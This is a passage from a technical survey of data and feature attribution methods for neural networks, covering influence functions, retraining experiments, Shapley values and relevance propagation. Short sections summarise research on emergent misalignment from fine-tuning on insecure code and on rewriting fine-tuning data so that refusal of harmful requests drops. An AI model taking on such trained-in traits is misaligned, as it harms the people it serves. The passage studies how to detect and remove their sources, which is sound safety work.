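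- **Proximity gap:** damping penalises any movement away from the trained parameters. In a model with one parameter, damping equal to the curvature halves the estimated change.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if the original training stopped early, retraining to the end also includes the effect of the extra training.
- **Linearization error:** the formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
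- **Solver error:** software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

The warm-start gap can be large even in a tiny model. Suppose a model predicts a·x1 + b·x2 and is trained on two examples. Example A has inputs (1, 1), example B has inputs (1, 0), and both have target 2. Starting from a = b = 0, gradient descent reaches a = 2 and b = 0, which fits both examples. At the test input (2, 0), the model predicts 4.

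If we now remove B and continue training from the trained parameters, nothing changes, because they already fit A. If we train again from zero, we get a = b = 1, the solution nearest to zero that fits A, and the prediction drops to 2. The influence score of B is 0, because an example that the model fits perfectly has a zero gradient. The score therefore agrees with continued training but misses the whole effect of training from scratch.

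Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling tasks. The first three gaps made up most of the total in every task. For most neural networks, the linearization and solver errors were at most a tenth as large. Better solvers would therefore do little to bring the estimates closer to the results of retraining.

### The question that influence functions answer

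If the first three gaps are differences between questions, one can define a new experiment that leaves them out. Bae and colleagues call its result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises the following quantity, which *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes out for groups of examples and uses in place of retraining as its standard of accuracy:

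(1/n) × [sum over training inputs of D(new output, old output)] + ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖².

θ₀ stands for the trained parameters, and ε is −1/n when z is removed. D is the Bregman divergence, a loss-dependent measure of how far an output has moved. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The first term keeps the model's outputs close to what they were, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θ₀.

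The line fitted to (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) shows the difference from retraining. Its best slope is 7/6, but suppose training stopped at a slope of 1, where the prediction at x = 3 is 3. These are the effects of removing (1, 2), without damping:

| Method | Change in the prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Retraining to the end without the point | 0 |
| PBRF | −0.6 |
| Influence function | −0.5 |

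Retraining gives 0 because leaving out (1, 2) lowers the prediction by 0.5, which cancels the 0.5 that longer training on all three points would have added. The influence function correctly estimates the effect of the removal, and Bae and colleagues argue that it is more useful than retraining in such cases. Across their tasks, influence estimates closely matched the PBRF even where they failed to match retraining.

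This defends the algorithms well, because they now have a definite target that researchers can measure, but it only partly defends the explanations. The PBRF starts from a finished model, which is enough for finding mislabelled data, one of the uses Bae and colleagues have in mind. But a publisher may want to know whether a model would have given the same answer if it had never seen a certain book. In the two-parameter model above, training without B would have changed the prediction from 4 to 2, but B's influence score is 0. The PBRF also leaves the prediction at 4, so it can't be used to answer the publisher's question either.

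### Following the training run

Another response is to differentiate through the training run, one update at a time, which is called unrolling. Sindlinger and colleagues write that two unrolling methods, SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025), could match leave-one-out retraining more closely. They tested neither because these methods are hard to scale to many queries.

Deng and colleagues studied the errors of this approach. The experiment they try to predict is narrower than ordinary retraining. One skips a training example in the update at a single step, keeps every other batch and its order the same, and measures the change in the final test loss. For plain gradient descent, the estimate is

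η · ∇L(test)ᵀ · [product over later steps of (I − η·H)] · ∇L(z),

where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature at each later step. The product tracks how later training changes the initial shift in the parameters. With one parameter, a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the shift by 0.8, so about 11% of it is left after ten steps.

This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which averages past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch caused more error than any other wrong assumption about the training procedure, and derived a version of the formula for AdamW. The table gives rank correlations between predictions and the results of actual retraining, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

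| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The right optimiser helps in every row, but the learning rate matters as much. The formula treats each update as linear, which causes errors that grow with the step size and accumulate until training ends. It is therefore most accurate for examples the model saw late in training. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error.

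A high score in this table doesn't mean that the formula predicts the effect of removing an example from training entirely. If training makes several passes over the data, an example skipped in one pass is used again in the next.

### One retrained model or many

Retraining is a noisy standard because two runs on the same data give different models. Suppose that a model's probability for some answer varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that removing one example lowers the average by 0.001. Comparing a single run with the example to a single run without it would mostly measure the difference between seeds. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

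In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed studying how removing an example would change the distribution of models that training could produce across random seeds. This can detect effects that an average hides, for instance if the removal makes the answer less predictable without changing its mean. The approach is useful for deciding what to put in a training set, but a method that follows a deployed model's own training run is more useful for explaining why that model gave an answer.

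### Removing a grammatical pattern from the corpus

These tests all compare one set of numbers with another. Sindlinger and colleagues used a three-step design to test whether the top-ranked examples are related to the behaviour one wants to explain.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and filter every sentence that contains it out of the training corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since the filtered sentences probably taught the model those answers.
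3. Compute influence scores for the full model and count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences have the property.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia for the factual tests. The grammatical tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and the model should assign a higher probability to the correct one. To focus on that difference, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, and the last column gives the best of the three results for the largest corpus.

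| Pattern and example pair | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top ten with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Negative polarity: "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
| Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
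| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so filtering removed most of the model's advantage over guessing on three of the patterns. It had much less effect on the quantifiers, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

Relevant training examples were harder to find for facts. A relevant example had to mention both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and at most 35% of the top ten examples did so for the openly licensed corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. The facts are also a weaker test because filtering lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts for the openly licensed corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

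K-FAC did best on all four patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. This is evidence that approximating curvature is worth the effort. But ranking by differences requires an incorrect sentence for comparison, which someone investigating an ordinary answer doesn't have. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence, the results stayed fairly similar for quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but it wasn't enough for negative polarity and reflexives.

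### Word matching as a rival

Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the sentences with BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. It scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. On reflexives, all of its top ten sentences had the pattern, compared with 30% for the best influence method. It tied on wh-islands and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

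BM25 succeeded on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself", and almost any sentence with that word contains a reflexive. It failed on facts for a similar reason. The difference in scores between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" depends only on the country, so BM25 gives a high score to any mention of France. It did much better on facts when it used only the correct sentence.

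*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports a more damaging comparison. A small model wrote text about Wikipedia subjects and was then trained for one more step on the ten passages a method ranked highest for that text. The test measured how much the text's probability changed, in either direction. It changed by 57.0% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random passages. The test may favour BM25, which selects passages that share the text's words, because an extra step on such passages is likely to have a large effect. The experiment also used TrackStar without its query-specific correction. Even so, a method that estimates influence should have done better than random selection here.

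### Examples that are only partly relevant

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the grammatical pattern were still related to it. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links a pronoun to a male subject, as "the boy hurt himself" does. For negative polarity, some sentences had a negation or a word like "ever", but not both.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the training examples in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some had the right relation but the wrong names, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany. Fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, and most of these are also counted in the 66% or the 19% because they mention a correct name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to rescaling gradients to the same length, which gives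 a single name more weight in a very short text.

Some of these results may be correct even though they look like errors. Sentences about Paris alone are far more common than sentences that connect it with France, and a model may learn to guess "France" partly from how often the word occurs. To find out whether the sentences without the right property helped, one has to remove them and retrain the model, because counting the sentences that have it doesn't test this.

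### Indirect evidence for grammar

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and used influence functions with EK-FAC to rank the sentences by how much they supported the correct member of each pair. They then set aside all sentences that contained the phenomenon directly, and trained new models without the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus).

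For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy on new test pairs fell more than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged across phenomena from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences picked by BM25 lowered accuracy less.

Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3. So the influence scores weren't just identifying sentences that are good for learning English in general.

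Many of these sentences share part of the phenomenon's structure. For example, one test checks whether a reflexive agrees with its subject when a relative clause separates them. One influential sentence for this test, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive and the subject but no relative clause. By Dai and colleagues' measure, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions of its phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

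For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison isn't quite even, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones by influence. Still, the result suggests that Sindlinger and colleagues' precision figures understate how many of the top-ranked sentences mattered.

This experiment is the strongest evidence here that influence functions find examples that matter, and it required retraining 270 models. It tested large groups of examples, though, and a group can matter even if many of its members don't. Dai and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of an effect. The drops were also largest for phenomena the models had barely learned. On one kind of question, the models were right only 31% of the time before any examples were removed.

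### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Results from fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a language model how to respond, are less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Using 300 such questions, they ranked the fine-tuning examples from those predicted to help most to those predicted to harm most, and took 2.5% from each end.

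They then tried three interventions on the same examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses. If the scores are right, doubling the weight of helpful examples or deleting harmful ones should make the model decline more often. Deleting and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses, either to decline or to answer, moved the models in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

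Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on the refusal of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B. These are its scores on one test, HarmBench, where higher is safer and the unmodified model scores 0.841:

| Intervention | Predicted helpful | Predicted harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Doubling the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewriting to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
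| Rewriting to do the opposite | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones raised it. The last row shows a real advantage over random choice, but on another test of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much (to 0.346) as rewriting the helpful ones (to 0.334). When Luo and colleagues rewrote the helpful examples as refusals, the score on a test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous also fell, from 0.516 to 0.252.

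Influence scores estimate the effect of changing a training example's weight, so the fair way to test them is to delete or upweight examples, and here they fail those tests. Rewriting the responses in highly ranked examples does work, which shows that the ranking finds examples related to the behaviour. That is useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but the new responses add information that the original examples did not contain.

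Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of their data and saw large effects. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained their models from scratch, whereas a model may already be able to decline requests before fine-tuning. The remaining fine-tuning examples may also teach the same behavior as the removed ones. When many examples are interchangeable, removing some changes little, even if each one had an effect during training.

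### Tracing unwanted traits

Developers often want to find the source of a general trait rather than of one answer. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that ordinary influence functions are poorly suited to finding the source of such a trait, because they explain one particular string of words. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief.

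The method replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of a concept's strength inside the model. This strength is the dot product of the activations in one layer with a direction that corresponds to the concept. Earlier work had found such directions for traits like "evil" and sycophancy. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the answer about revenge, the method retrieved examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

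To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets: bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained models for the trait. Every method they tried could find examples whose removal changed the trait, and Concept Influence did so most reliably. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the top-ranked examples produced a score about ten times as high.

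These datasets make the task easier than usual, because half of the examples are bad by design. Kowal and colleagues also used a collection of real conversations with assistants, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the whole collection raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from the simplest method, which uses no gradients and ranks examples by the dot product of their activations with the "evil" direction. When the model was fine-tuned on just the 5% of examples that this method rated safest, it still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8.

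The simple method took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, not counting the approximation of the inverse Hessian. It finds text that resembles the trait, which was enough to filter toxic conversations. It sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, where nothing in the text looks evil and the harm appears only after training. The gradient-based methods were more reliable there.

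## When must Shapley values and relevance propagation give the same numbers?

Shapley values and the basic rule of relevance propagation must give the same numbers if the model is a weighted sum of its features and absent features are set to zero. Few networks are this simple, but the linear case is a useful starting point because the two methods calculate the same number in different ways.

### Linear models

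Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years from two investments:

capital = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2.

When x1 is $100,000 and x2 is $1,000, the prediction is $115,000. The following methods all credit each feature with its weight times its value, which is $105,000 for x1 and $10,000 for x2.

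- **Shapley values:** adding a feature raises the output by its weight times its value, whichever features are already present. Averaging over the orders therefore changes nothing.
- **Taylor decomposition:** the slope for a feature is its weight everywhere, and its distance from the root point at zero is its value.
- **Input removal:** setting a feature to zero lowers the output by its weight times its value.
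- **Basic rule:** the single neuron's relevance equals its sum, so an input's portion is (weight × value / sum) × sum.
- **Integrated gradients:** the average slope on the way from zero is the weight, and the method multiplies it by the value.

Samek and colleagues collect these results for every linear model without a constant term. The gradient alone, (1.05, 10), ranks the investments in the opposite order because it measures how much another dollar in each would return rather than how much each contributed to the $115,000.

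Attribution methods that share three common properties must agree on linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough model, any attribution that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient × input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the model is linear, so sensible scores on a linear model are only weak evidence for a method.

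Adding a constant to the model doesn't change the feature scores. The constant cancels out of the Shapley values because it is also in the baseline output, and the basic rule assigns it a separate share. Changing the baseline can change the Shapley values but not the basic rule's scores, because the basic rule doesn't use a baseline. If the baseline is an investor with $100,000 in x1 and nothing in x2, the Shapley values become $0 and $10,000, while the basic rule still gives $105,000 and $10,000.

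Some of the methods also agree on curved functions, as long as the features don't interact. For f = x1² + x2 at (3, 1), Shapley values, input removal and integrated gradients all give (9, 1). Gradient × input gives (18, 1), because the slope of x1² at 3 is twice its average slope between 0 and 3.

### ReLU networks without biases

Although a ReLU network is not linear, if it has no biases, multiplying its input by any positive α multiplies its output by α, so f(αx) = α·f(x). For example, doubling every feature doubles every sum in the first layer, so the same ReLUs stay on and their outputs double. The same happens in each later layer. The gradient is also the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, except at zero itself.

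Gradient × input, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero and the basic rule of relevance propagation must then give the same scores. The gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, so the average that integrated gradients uses equals the gradient at the input. The basic rule, written as a modified gradient, replaces each ReLU's slope with its output divided by its input, which equals the slope. Samek and colleagues prove these equalities, and Ancona and colleagues extend them to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a baseline of zero. All four methods give (4, 0) for the small network.

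Matching heatmaps from these methods on such a network are therefore not independent confirmation. The methods also share the gradient's noise, and Samek and colleagues point out that integrating from zero does not smooth it here. In their own experiments, they average over several paths that start at random points near zero.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, extend the result to functions for which f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x). Integrated gradients from zero is then gradient × input divided by k. They use the case k = 1 to speed up training methods that penalise a network for relying on unwanted features, which require new attributions at every step. Integrated gradients normally takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but only one for a network built without biases. Hesse and colleagues report that leaving out the biases had a surprisingly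 small effect on accuracy.

Shapley values can break this equality because they depend on the outputs at inputs where only some features are set to zero, and these inputs lie off the line from zero to the input. In the small network, (0, 1) is on the other side of the kink at x1 = x2, which is why x2 gets 0.5 instead of 0. The neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) has no such kink between zero and the input, and for h2 alone all the methods give (2, 1). With d features, agreement is guaranteed if all 2^d inputs formed by zeroing a subset of the features lie in one linear region or on its edge. A deep network with thousands of features is unlikely to meet this condition.

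### What breaks the equalities in practice

Most networks have biases, and a bias can make the methods give different scores even when there is only one input feature. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3. Shapley values and integrated gradients, both with a baseline of zero, give x a score of 2. Gradient × input and the basic rule give it 3, and the basic rule assigns the remaining −1 to the bias.

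The basic rule still equals gradient × input, because this equality holds for every ReLU network, with or without biases. Ancona and colleagues prove this, as does *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021). The equality also makes the basic rule easier to compute. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that gradient × input involves no fractions, so it doesn't need an ε to keep a denominator away from zero.

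Other activation functions can break this equality too. The sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. At an input of 0.01 its slope is about 0.25, but its output divided by its input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids.

*XAI for Transformers* uses special rules for attention and normalisation layers that preserve the total where gradient × input would not, so its scores differ from gradient × input by design. In ordinary ReLU networks, the gamma and z⁺ rules also differ from gradient × input by design. Samek and colleagues show that the gamma rule corresponds to a Taylor expansion of each neuron around a particular root point, but this does not make it an expansion of the whole network.

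The equalities also depend on what zero means in the data. Suppose a linear neuron outputs the temperature in Celsius. At 20 °C, the basic rule gives the temperature a score of 20. If the data were in kelvin, the neuron would need a bias of about −273 to give the same output, and the basic rule would give 293 to the temperature and −273 to the bias. The Shapley value would stay at 20 if the baseline were also converted, from 0 °C to about 273 K.

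### What the SHAP unification does and doesn't show

Lundberg and Lee put relevance propagation in the same class as SHAP, the methods that explain a prediction as a constant plus one score for each feature that is present. They argue that only Shapley values combine local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

Belonging to this class is a weak condition. Any list of d scores, even random numbers, has the required form once we add a constant to make the total right. We therefore know from membership how to read the scores, but we can't conclude that relevance propagation estimates Shapley values.

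The argument that relevance propagation belongs to the class also has a gap. Lundberg and Lee describe it as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero, and conclude that an absent feature has the value zero. But in a network with biases, setting all the features to zero does not usually make every hidden activation zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule matches DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero if there are no biases and every activation function is zero at zero. For ReLU(x − 1), the basic rule leaves −1 for the constant, but the neuron outputs 0 when x is absent and can never output −1.

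The uniqueness theorem does have a real consequence for networks without biases. There the basic rule has local accuracy and missingness, so where it differs from Shapley values, it must break consistency or the symmetry axiom that Lundberg and Lee wrongly considered redundant. A second network shows that it breaks consistency:

k1 = ReLU(x2 − x1/4)

k2 = ReLU(x1/4 − x2)

output = k1 + k2

At (2, 1), adding x2 raises this network's output from 0 to 1 if x1 is absent, and leaves it at 0.5 if x1 is present. These changes, 1 and 0, are the same as in the original small network, so consistency requires x2 to have the same score in both. Its Shapley value is 0.5 in both, but the basic rule gives it 0 in the original network and 1 in this one.

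This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know what happens when features are set to zero. But consistency compares models only by their outputs at partly zeroed inputs, outputs the basic rule never uses. Near (2, 1), the two networks respond differently to x2, with slopes of 0 and 1.

Other axioms lead to other methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that, within a certain class of methods, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity. The paper also notes that researchers found counterexamples to earlier uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, much as Sundararajan and Najmi did for SHAP.

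Lundberg and Lee supported their choice of axioms with a user study. In one task, 52 people read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, whereas gradient × input would give the whole $5 to the first man. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. However, Shapley designed his rule for exactly this kind of situation, in which people share earnings, so the result is weaker evidence about how to credit pixels.

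### Four answers for the small network

These are the main scores from earlier sections for the small network at (2, 1), with zero as the baseline where a method needs one:

| Scores for (x1, x2) | Method | What the score for x2 measures |
|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5) | Shapley values | The average effect of adding x2, which is 1 without x1 and 0 with it |
| (4, 0) | Basic rule, gradient × input, integrated gradients, Rescale rule | The slope for x2 at the input, which is 0, times its value |
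| (3, 1) | z⁺ rule | What x2 adds to h2, ignoring what it takes away from h1 |
| (2, 2) | w² rule | The size of the weights on x2, whatever its value |

All four pairs add up to 4. Completeness gives one equation for two unknown scores, so any pair of the form (4 − t, t) satisfies it. For an image with 50,176 pixels, completeness leaves 50,175 of the scores free.

Setting inputs to zero can't show which of the pairs is right. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 3, setting x2 to zero leaves it unchanged, and setting both to zero lowers it by 4. To predict all three results, the scores would have to be 3 and 0 but add up to 4, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of gradient × input, integrated gradients, the epsilon rule, the Rescale rule and input removal can predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly.

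On this test, the scores (4, 0) are correct for x2 but too high by 1 for x1, and (3, 1) are correct for x1 but too high by 1 for x2. The Shapley values are too high by 0.5 for both inputs, which gives the smallest total squared error of any pair that adds up to 4. Kernel SHAP finds Shapley values by minimising this kind of error, so they were bound to do well. For small changes to x2 around its current value, the score of 0 is the better guide.

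### Separate effects and joint effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain such differences by breaking the output into parts. A feature has a separate effect, which doesn't depend on the other features. A group of features can also have a joint effect, which disappears if any member of the group is absent. They give the example of a network that recognises study rooms, whose output is

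3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each feature is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. When all three objects are present, the output of 5 consists of a separate effect of 3 for the book and a joint effect of 2 for the group.

Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so the book gets 3.67, and the desk and lamp get 0.67 each. Input removal gives the whole joint effect to every member of the group. Its scores of 5, 2 and 2 are correct for removing one object at a time, but they add up to 9.

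For other functions, Deng and colleagues find the parts with a Taylor expansion around the baseline that includes terms of every order. Terms with one feature belong to its separate effect, and terms with several features belong to their joint effect. They prove that the joint effect equals a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which requires only the outputs with different features present. For two features it is

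J = f(both) − f(x1 only) − f(x2 only) + f(neither).

This formula also works for the small network, although a ReLU has no ordinary Taylor expansion at its kink at zero. The separate effects (4 for x1 and 1 for x2) and the joint effect (−1) are the values of the three simple games used earlier to derive the Shapley values.

Most of the disagreement in the table above comes from how the methods assign this −1. Shapley values split it equally between x1 and x2. Assigning all of it to x2 gives the scores (4, 0), and assigning all of it to x1 gives (3, 1). Input removal assigns the full −1 to each input, which gives (3, 0). The w² rule's (2, 2) makes little sense in these terms, because it would assign −2 to x1 and +1 to x2.

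The function f = x1·x2 has no separate effects when the baseline is zero, so the whole output is a joint effect. The next table gives the scores at (2, 3), along with those for x1²·x2:

| Method | Treatment of a joint effect | x1·x2 = 6 | x1²·x2 = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Equal shares | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |
| Integrated gradients | Shares in proportion to the powers | (3, 3) | (8, 4) |
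| Input removal | The whole effect to each feature | (6, 6) | (12, 12) |
| Gradient × input | Uses the slope at the input | (6, 6) | (24, 12) |

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the first function but not on the second. Shapley values depend only on the function's output with each feature present or absent, so squaring x1 does not change how they divide the joint effect between the features. Integrated gradients also depends on how the output grows between the baseline and the input, and x1² grows faster than x2. Its scores equal gradient × input divided by 2 for the first function and by 3 for the second, as Hesse and colleagues' result predicts.

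Gradient × input fits this account less well than the other methods. Deng and colleagues say it keeps only each feature's first-order separate effect, but in their proof they expand the function around the input instead of the baseline. Around the baseline of zero, the first-order terms of x1·x2 are both 0, while gradient × input gives each feature the full 6.

Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for judging methods. A method should account for nearly all of the output's Taylor expansion, assign no part of an effect to a feature that wasn't involved in it, and divide each effect into shares that add up to that effect. They judge that Shapley values, integrated gradients, the Rescale rule and Deep SHAP satisfy all three. Gradient × input and the epsilon rule fail the first, the alpha-beta and deep Taylor rules fail the second, and input removal fails the third.

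These verdicts have limits. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule (the epsilon rule with ε = 0) and integrated gradients from zero give identical scores, so one can hardly be more faithful than the other. Most proofs about methods that work backwards through the layers cover only one layer at a time. Deep SHAP divides joint effects equally within a layer, but it still gives (4, 0) for the small network instead of the Shapley values. The principles don't determine whether to use Shapley values or integrated gradients, since their scores for x1²·x2, (6, 6) and (8, 4), both satisfy all three.

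## How far do explanations of the same input agree in practice?

Shapley values and relevance propagation are guaranteed to agree only on linear models and a few closely related ones. For most networks, one has to choose a metric and measure how much the two explanations differ.

Scores are a poor basis for comparing explanations from different methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. The interviewees instead checked which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these checks.

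### Six measures and one loan application

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the linear model

score = 0.1·savings + 0.1·income + years in job − debt − late payments,

where amounts of money are in thousands of dollars. One applicant has savings of $40,000, an income of $30,000, two years in the job, a debt of $5,000 and one late payment, so the score is 3. The average applicant has savings of $10,000, an income of $50,000, six years in the job, a debt of $11,000 and two late payments. These are the exact Shapley values for two baselines:

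| Feature | Baseline of zeros | Average applicant as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −5 | +6 |
| Savings | +4 | +3 |
| Income | +3 | −2 |
| Years in job | +2 | −4 |
| Late payments | −1 | +1 |

If we rank the features by size, ignoring signs, the top three are debt, savings and income in the first column, and debt, years in job and savings in the second. The six measures then come out as follows:

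| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top-three features in common | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Top-three features in the same place | 1 of 3 (debt) |
| Sign agreement | Common top-three features with the same sign | 1 of 3 (savings) |
| Signed rank agreement | Top-three features with the same place and sign | 0 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.7 |
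| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 8 of 10 |

The rank correlation of 0.7 overstates the agreement because it ignores the signs of the scores. Debt is the strongest point against the applicant in one explanation and the strongest point in favour in the other. If we rank the features from most positive to most negative, the correlation falls to −0.3. Létoffé and colleagues ranked SHAP scores both with and without their signs when comparing them with their own scores.

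The measures also have different chance levels. Two random orders have an average rank correlation of 0 and agree, on average, on the order of half of all pairs. For feature agreement, the chance level depends on how long the lists are. If each list has five of seven features, any two lists share at least three, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average.

### Six methods on four datasets

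Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They did not test layer-wise relevance propagation, but its basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network, so some of the results apply to it too.

Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The third contained sentences from news articles, which an LSTM (an older type of text network) sorted by topic. The image model was ResNet-18, a photograph classifier.

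For the network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. The methods formed two groups. Gradient × input and integrated gradients agreed strongly with each other, as did the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but every pair with one method from each group disagreed strongly. This is expected because the first group estimates each feature's share of the output, while the second estimates the slope of the output with respect to each feature.

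Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, the dataset with more features. On both datasets, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression.

On the news sentences, Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, since one extra word at the top of one list moves all the others down a place and can reduce the agreement to 0. Rank correlation is less strict, but it was still only 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the other methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME.

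Agreement varied most on images. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each photograph, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the difference. The choice of methods probably matters too, because LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit weighted linear models to masked inputs, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad come from the two groups that disagreed on COMPAS.

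### How people choose between explanations

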